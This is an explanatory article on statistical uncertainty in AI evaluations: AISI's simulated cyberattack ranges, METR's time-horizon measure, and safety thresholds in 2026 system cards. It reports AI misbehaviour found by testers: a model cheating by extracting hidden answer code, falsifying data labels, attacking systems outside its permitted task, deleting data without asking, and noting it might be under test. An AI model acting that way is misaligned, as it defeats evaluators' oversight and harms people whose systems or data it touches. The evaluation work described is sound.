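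The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be the time for its fastest attempt, so a report should also state which attempt or attempts the figure describes.

### How AISI reported the uncertainty

AISI gave the number of successes and attempts for The Last Ones, so readers can calculate the intervals themselves. Its charts plot the average number of steps against tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst attempt to the best.

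This band runs from the worst attempt to the best, so more attempts can only widen it, whereas they narrow a confidence interval. The two are easy to confuse. A further attempt has up to an 18% chance of landing outside a band based on ten attempts, and up to a 33% chance with five. In the April chart, several older models had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so their bands could narrow at that point just because there were fewer attempts. AISI marked the change with a dashed line and listed the number of attempts in the caption, which is good practice.

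In the May post, AISI published 95% bands for a different measure, which it calculated by resampling both tasks and attempts. Tasks can't be resampled here because there is only one range.

Most of AISI's written caveats concern bias. For example, the ranges have no active defenders, which makes them easier than many real networks, while token limits make the models look weaker. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do at their best, but not of the completion rate, since 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%.

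### When one success is enough

AISI could fairly answer that it was not trying to measure a rate. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete this attack without human help. A model would not finish a 32-step attack by a lucky guess, as it might answer a multiple-choice question, so 3 successes in 10 attempts are ample proof.

This argument is sound, and asking for 42 attempts before accepting such a claim would be a mistake. Even a milder requirement can miss a real capability. To rule out lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail that requirement 53% of the time. They did not apply this rule to The Last Ones.

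An existence proof depends on the quality of the test rather than the number of successes. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. All 23 successes began with that extra access, so they prove that the models can finish with it, but no number of such successes would prove that they can finish from the intended starting point.

The proof also covers only the simulated network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access. That conclusion is plausible, but the ten attempts can't support it alone. It also depends on expert judgement about how similar those systems are to the simulated network.

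As with the unsolved contest problems, failures do not prove that a model cannot complete the attack. Fisher's test comparing Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 with Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.21, so being the first to finish is, on its own, weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model.

How often a model succeeds matters to anyone judging the danger. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from 11% to 60%. An attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once 43% of the time at the bottom of that range and 99% of the time at the top. If a failed first try alerts the defenders, the chance of success on that try may be all that matters. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that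 AI can "reliably" compromise any hardened organisation.

Small samples can still reveal very large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, failing all three would give a p-value of 0.002.

A claim that two models are about equal needs as much evidence as a claim that one is better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview, citing AISI's first result of 2 of 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, along with results on shorter challenges. The 95% interval for the difference on the simulated attack runs from a 26-percentage-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 44-percentage-point lead for Mythos Preview.

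## METR's time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

AISI's simulated attack was a single task that would take an expert about 20 hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has 228 tasks, from a few seconds to more than 20 hours long. It summarizes a model's results on all of them as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. But only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, so the horizons of the best models depend on a small part of the test.

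### From task results to a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
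2. The model attempts every task several times (usually six to eight), and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The first step isn't always possible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

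The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. For a task of length $t$, the predicted success rate is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of 0.6. This curve is so shallow that doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%, so an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate near the horizon moves the horizon by a factor of two.

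A model with a 50% success rate at some task length can solve some tasks of that length every time and others never. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with the contest problems, extra attempts at the same tasks can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

### How two long tasks move the horizon

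Suppose a small suite has 20 tasks and a model attempts each one once. Columns A, B and C show three possible sets of results, which differ only on the two longest tasks. The numbers are made up, and the horizons come from fitting the curve above to each column.

| Task length | Tasks | Passes, A | Passes, B | Passes, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
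| 2 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **50% horizon** | | 4.1 hours | 7.3 hours | 41 hours |
| **80% horizon** | | 1.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.1 hours |

Two extra passes multiply the 50% horizon by ten and put it far beyond the longest task in the suite. They also lower the 80% horizon, even though the model did better, because passes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

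METR's own results show the same sensitivity. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the curve.

Opus 4.6 is an example in the other direction. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop to high scores on RE-Bench, a group of just five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the scores are probably genuine. Still, an evaluator could reasonably have used only private tasks and published a horizon 40% lower.

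### The bootstrap behind the intervals

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each round resamples families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve. The interval comes from the spread of the resulting horizons. METR also gives each task in a family of $m$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

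This interval is meant for generalized accuracy, since it estimates how far the horizon would move with a new set of tasks. It is much too wide for comparing two results on the same tasks. When METR changed its testing software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes (49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but the difference between the two set-ups was significant in a paired test across tasks.

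METR's suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more. A simple bootstrap redraw of 228 tasks would usually draw those five between one and ten times in total, which is why the intervals of the best models are so wide. As with the 20 questions, the bootstrap can only redraw existing tasks, so it can't include other long tasks, on which a model might do quite differently.

### Where the suite runs out

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show that the extra tasks helped a good deal.

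| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
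| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The shortage of long tasks eased for little more than three months. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

It is right to report a lower bound when a model reaches the end of a test, but "at least 16 hours" is easy to misread. Sixteen hours is the length beyond which METR has too few tasks to trust its estimate. It is not the lower limit of the 95% interval, which is 8.5 hours. The upper limit of 55 hours is even less reliable, because no task is longer than 30 hours and the figure therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

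Five tasks are very few for deciding whether a model's success rate is above or below 50%. If a model solves four of the five, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 38% to 96%. The whole interval is above 50% only if the model solves all five, which gives a lower limit of 57%. A report on a result like this could therefore say "above 8.5 hours, with no reliable upper limit", and give the number of tasks beyond 16 hours.

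People who run similar tests have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's Astra does without writing out its reasoning, on a set of tasks it has nearly mastered. It reports a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would.

METR responded by finding longer tasks, and published an update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, a claim the January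 suite could not have supported. But long tasks take many hours to calibrate. Having four people attempt one 40-hour task takes up to 160 hours of skilled work, and only the successful attempts count towards the task's length.

### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap accounts for chance in the tasks and attempts, but it assumes that the shape of the curve and the human times are correct. In March, METR (2026) examined both assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after finding a mistake in its own fits. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. With the same test results, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12 hours.

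METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. With the standard logistic curve, improving a model's results can lower its horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit poorly, and the best fit is a shallower curve that crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the best fit is steeper and crosses 50% earlier.

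METR compared curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian improved on this by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. In their fit, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

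Errors in the human times are a larger worry. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they look, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected figure. The method is shaky because it extrapolates beyond the data, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%.

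Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR ignores these attempts, but the people who failed a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also made the intervals 14% wider. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

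METR responds that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Both points are fair, but the first is weaker than it sounds, because a bias that raises an estimate also raises its interval. If an estimate is a third too high, the corrected value can lie inside the published interval while the corrected interval extends well below it.

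### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

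| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row contains neither of the other two estimates, so readers who saw only that row would badly underestimate the uncertainty. The interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

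Each treatment also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules. This may understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Discarding the attempts biases the score unless models cheat equally often on tasks they could and couldn't solve honestly.

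METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, this horizon can't serve as separate evidence for the trend.

### What the chart can support

METR sometimes gives the range before the point estimate. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon "between 75m and 350m", followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. Press coverage of Sol was also careful. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* both explained how the figure depended on the scoring.

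Elsewhere, writers tend to quote the point estimate alone. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which confuses task length with ability. *AGI Progress Journal* derives a doubling time of 49 days from the horizons of two models released 56 days apart, GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (originally 870 minutes), and suggests a breakthrough at Anthropic. METR's March correction would have raised the doubling time to 65 days if it had left GPT-5.2's horizon unchanged.

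Trends over several models are also sensitive to the choice of starting year. In the January data, the doubling time is 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, which means annual growth by factors of about 4, 7 and 17. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or annual growth by a factor of roughly 5 to 11. Its table has no interval for the trend since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* uses a growth factor of about 10 a year to argue that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away, though it expects growth to slow.

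*How to game the METR plot* argues against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines or competition between countries from what it counts as just 14 samples. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that there are 228 tasks in total but few that determine the best models' horizons, because a model's horizon depends on the tasks it passes about half the time.

These objections are much stronger against single horizons and short trends than against the long one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon went from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months. If both figures were wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the true number would be 4.5 or 8.5 doublings, and the doubling time would still lie between about 4 and 7 months. The same errors in the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 could turn the 49-day doubling into a decline,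 or into a doubling every 18 days. (The two models attempted the same tasks, so some of the error is shared and this overstates the problem.)

ErnestScribbler's results agree with this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the measured growth would be too slow. Changing the mix of tasks can also affect the growth rate. The January enlargement lowered the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly by reducing GPT-4's horizon and raising GPT-5's.

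METR partly agrees with its critics, calling the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and saying it needs more long tasks. It found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they note that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

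The intervals on the chart don't show whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the chart with data from inside two companies. He estimates that, at 80% success, the horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster.

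METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons will differ by orders of magnitude between fields. Its November update also tested models on work that needs judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

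## Pass rates and safety thresholds in the system cards of 2026

Developers also use small tests to decide how dangerous a new model is and which safeguards it needs. They publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5.5, appeared in September. Google publishes simpler overviews, listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and sometimes a separate safety report, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

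All three companies define levels of dangerous capability in advance and test whether a new model has reached them. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 level concerns new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its levels as those at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards. If a test score is too low by chance, a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

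### Results with known counts

The table lists results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol where the number of items or runs is known or can be worked out. All the results except FrontierMath come from the Astra card, whose text gives no intervals for them. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Test | Model | Items or runs | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReproBAIT (rebuilding published biology models) | Astra | 6 tasks | 83% of published performance | not a pass rate |
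| ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | Astra | 41 flaws, best of 5 attempts | 100% | 91 to 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | probably 42 problems | 97.6% | 88 to 99.6% |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in lab work) | Astra | 156 questions on 52 protocols | 48.44% | 41 to 56% |
| DNA design | Astra | 550 tasks for 11 proteins | 11.27% | 9 to 14% |
| Supply-chain attack, rules silent on internet use | Astra | 499 runs | 60 attacks | 9.5 to 15% |
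| Supply-chain attack, internet use forbidden | Astra | 500 runs | 2 attacks | 0.1 to 1.4% |
| Falsifying data labels | Sol | 100 runs of one task | 36 | 27 to 46% |
| Falsifying data labels | Astra | 10,000 runs of one task | 17 | 0.11 to 0.27% |
| Falsifying data labels, harm explained | Astra | 20,000 runs of one task | 0 | 0 to 0.02% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Sol | 54,218 tasks | 73 flags | 0.11 to 0.17% |
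| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Astra | 54,218 tasks | 34 flags | 0.04 to 0.09% |

The intervals are calculated as if every run were independent, which makes some of them too narrow. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, ran it 10,000 times on a single simulated research task. Those runs are ample evidence that Astra falsifies labels less often than Sol on this task, but not on others. AISI's use of a single network has the same limitation. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, but for other reasons. Its testing lasted three days, and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test.

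With six tasks, ReproBAIT is the smallest set in the table. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, reports that Astra reached 83% of published performance and Sol 69%. This 14-point gap would be statistically significant only if the six per-task differences between the models had a standard deviation below about 13 points. Readers would need only those six differences to check this.

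OpenAI warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws in ExploitBench, a problem that no interval around the score can show. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI responded by building a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, which addresses the problem better than widening the interval would.

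Newer tests are also small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, released in November 2026. Bio-Probe asks a model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the Wilson interval would run from 50 to 86%, so the model might be doing no better than a coin toss. OpenAI labels the test exploratory, which is fair for a set of this size.

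Developers do report uncertainty for some results. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, and notes that one decline in an image test is not statistically significant. Anthropic describes a slight drop in Opus 5.5's election integrity results as within the margin of error. Two of the outside testers, AISI and Apollo, supplied counts for their results in the table, so readers can calculate intervals for them.

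### Recovering a missing denominator

When a report gives only a percentage, a reader can use the rounding to work out which counts are possible. The reader multiplies a candidate denominator $n$ by the published rate, rounds to the nearest whole number $k$, and checks whether $k/n$ rounds back to the published figure. This can exclude denominators below 100 for whole percentages and below 1,000 for percentages with one decimal place, but none larger, because from those sizes upwards every percentage has a count that fits.

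OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a more precise 97.6%, on Epoch AI's corrected set of 43 problems. No whole number of correct answers out of 43 gives 97.6%, since 42 correct is 97.7% and 41 is 95.3%. The score fits 41 out of 42, or 40 out of 41, so at least one problem was probably left out. Repeated attempts at all 43 problems could also average 97.6%, but only with 19 or more attempts per problem.

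The missing problem hardly affects the interval, which runs from about 88% to 99.6% for both 41 of 42 and 42 of 43. It matters more for the score on this exact set, which falls to 41 of 43, or 95.3%, if Astra attempted 42 problems and the omitted one counts as a failure.

AISI's results for supply-chain attacks are harder to pin down. In these simulations, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge could attack outside software projects that were not part of its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. If both models had the same number of runs, these are some of the possibilities:

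| Runs per model | Astra's attacks | Sol's attacks | Interval, Astra | Interval, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 3 | 18 to 43% | 2 to 17% |
| 253 | 74 | 16 | 24 to 35% | 4 to 10% |
| 1,000 | 292 | 63 | 26 to 32% | 5 to 8% |

The first row works only if 6.25% is rounded up to 6.3%. There cannot have been 500 runs each, because 31 attacks would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%. The system card's 60 attacks in 499 runs come to 12%, so the 29.2% must come from other runs or from another way of counting.

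The percentages therefore support the comparison, even though the exact counts can't be recovered from them. Even with 48 runs each, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.006, so Astra's higher rate is unlikely to be chance if the runs are independent. Astra's true rate is much less certain, and an upper end of 43% could lead to a different decision about safeguards than one of 32%.

The same check finds mismatches elsewhere in the card. Sol's 13.7% on the DNA design test matches no count out of 550, since 75 successes would be 13.6% and 76 would be 13.8%. Astra's 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench matches no count out of 156. If Astra answered all 156 questions equally often, it must have attempted each at least seven times. A smaller set of questions would also fit, such as 62 correct out of 128. These mismatches suggest that the scores use a denominator other than the published number of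 items, not that the scores are wrong.

### When a test finds no failures

Several of Astra's safety results are zeros. The Wilson formula gives an interval for a zero, but you can use a simpler rule without a calculator.

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

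$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 = -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. This is known as the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

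At 95% confidence, a test with no failures in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. These limits are one-sided, with all of the 5% chance of error at one end. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for 20 trials without a failure is slightly higher, at 16%.

Readers can't put an upper limit on a rate reported as zero unless they know the number of runs. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and plants a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model has no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that system 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs next to these figures, but it adds that Astra solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. That figure implies at least 75 runs, because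 one success in fewer runs would round to a higher percentage. With no attacks in 75 runs, Astra's true attack rate could still be as high as 4%.

Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. If that figure describes the same runs, there were at least 400 of them, and the limit drops to about 0.7%. But the test has only two planted systems, so it provides little evidence about how Astra would treat others, as OpenAI also warns.

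Results from simulated office work show why a zero needs this caution. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, and in 0.3% of runs with them. OpenAI wrote those instructions to make the model more careful. The true rate was probably never zero, and the first set of runs happened to include no disruptions, although the instructions may have backfired.

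### Small rates and millions of uses

A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses. If a model completes 299 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a 1,000-run test has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people then use the model a million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

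The coding simulation in the table above is large enough to measure a rare behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and had another model flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. Astra's 34 flags correspond to about 630 per million tasks, with an interval from roughly 450 to 880. Sol's rate was about 1,350 per million, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI notes that outside customers use the models differently, so these rates may not apply to them.

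Even a low failure rate is a problem when attackers can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's tests, web pages and documents contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, which cuts successful attacks by a factor of 18. At that rate, a million attempts would still produce about 2,100 successes.

Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran a similar test with 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's figure would imply a success rate of 0.6% per attempt, but it could also come from a few scenarios in which attacks always succeed. As with pass@k, the average success rate per attempt should appear next to the 15-attempt figure.

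### Ruling out a capability

Safety decisions often depend on a rule-out, the claim that a model lacks a capability. To support a rule-out, the upper limit of the score's uncertainty interval must be below the threshold. A score below the threshold is not enough, because a model whose true pass rate is above the threshold can score below it by luck.

Until recently, OpenAI used a threshold of 30% for a test of predicting which proteins bind together. On a hypothetical set of 20 questions, a model with a true pass rate of 30% would score below the threshold, with 5 or fewer passes, 42% of the time. A model with a true rate of 40% would still do so 13% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the score would too often conclude that these models were below the threshold.

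The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit fixes this. It is 28% for 2 passes out of 20 and 34% for 3, so the evaluator can rule out a rate of 30% only with 2 passes or fewer. A model with a true rate of 30% then qualifies less than 4% of the time. However, many harmless models also fail to qualify, as the last column shows for a model with a true rate of 15%.

| Questions | Most passes that rule out 30% | Chance that a model at 15% qualifies |
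|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 40% |
| 50 | 9 | 79% |
| 100 | 22 | 98% |

A test with 100 questions works well for a model this far below the threshold, but with only 20, the evaluator has to accept either weak evidence that the model is below it or frequent false alarms.

One of OpenAI's thresholds passes this check. It applies to a test in which a model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus's protein shell will package genetic material. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. OpenAI's provisional threshold for Critical biological capability was 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528.

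An interval for a correlation $r$ usually starts with a transformation that makes its errors closer to normal:

$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE_z \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+r^2/2}{n-3}}$$

Astra's score gives $z = 0.587$ with a standard error of 0.032. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.640, or a correlation of 0.565 after converting back. This is below 0.600, so chance in the choice of variants doesn't change the decision. It could have changed it with fewer than about 280 variants. With 60 variants, the same score would have had an upper limit of 0.67.

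This calculation treats the variants as independent, although they all belong to one protein, and it ignores variation between runs of the model. Even so, system cards could report a calculation like this beside every rule-out.

Thresholds can also have sampling error. OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. Astra scored 48.44%. The claim is that the model exceeds the threshold, so the lower limit matters. Each lab protocol has three questions, and in the worst case all three always have the same result, which leaves the equivalent of 52 independent questions. Even then, the one-sided lower limit for Astra is 37.4%, just above the threshold.

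The 12 experts are the weaker part of the comparison. The chance that all 12 fall below the true 80th percentile of experts is $0.8^{12}$, or 7%, so even their highest score is not a 95% upper limit for that percentile. By the same calculation as the rule of three, such a limit would require 14 experts. For Astra, underestimating the threshold would at worst mean more safeguards than necessary. If a developer used such a threshold to clear a model, it would be safer to underestimate it than to overestimate it.

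### How developers defend these decisions

No developer claims to decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold from a single score. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across many tests, and because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Experts who read a model's answers can find such weaknesses even when the pass rate is imprecise, and a confidence interval for the pass rate does not include this evidence.

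Combining many tests also reduces the role of luck, but less so when their results are correlated. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on four tests, so that it has an even chance of scoring below the threshold on each. It would score below on all four 6% of the time if the tests were independent, and 20% of the time if the correlation between results were 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because the tests in one system card often share a model version, a testing team and a prompting method.

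Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual rise in scores. On a 100-item test, a 5-point rise is usually within the margin of error, but four such rises in a row add up to 20 points. Developers can avoid this problem by also comparing each new model with the first one they judged to be below the safety threshold.

Expert judgement carries the most weight where tests no longer work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic card, Mowshowitz complains that the company could no longer rule out a high level of autonomous research ability by testing and relied on a survey of its staff. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *Claude Opus 5* to the later model's autonomy tests, which were too easy to distinguish the best models. Adding items of the same difficulty would not help. But a staff survey is also a small sample, and colleagues may share blind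 spots, so it needs a published count like any other test.

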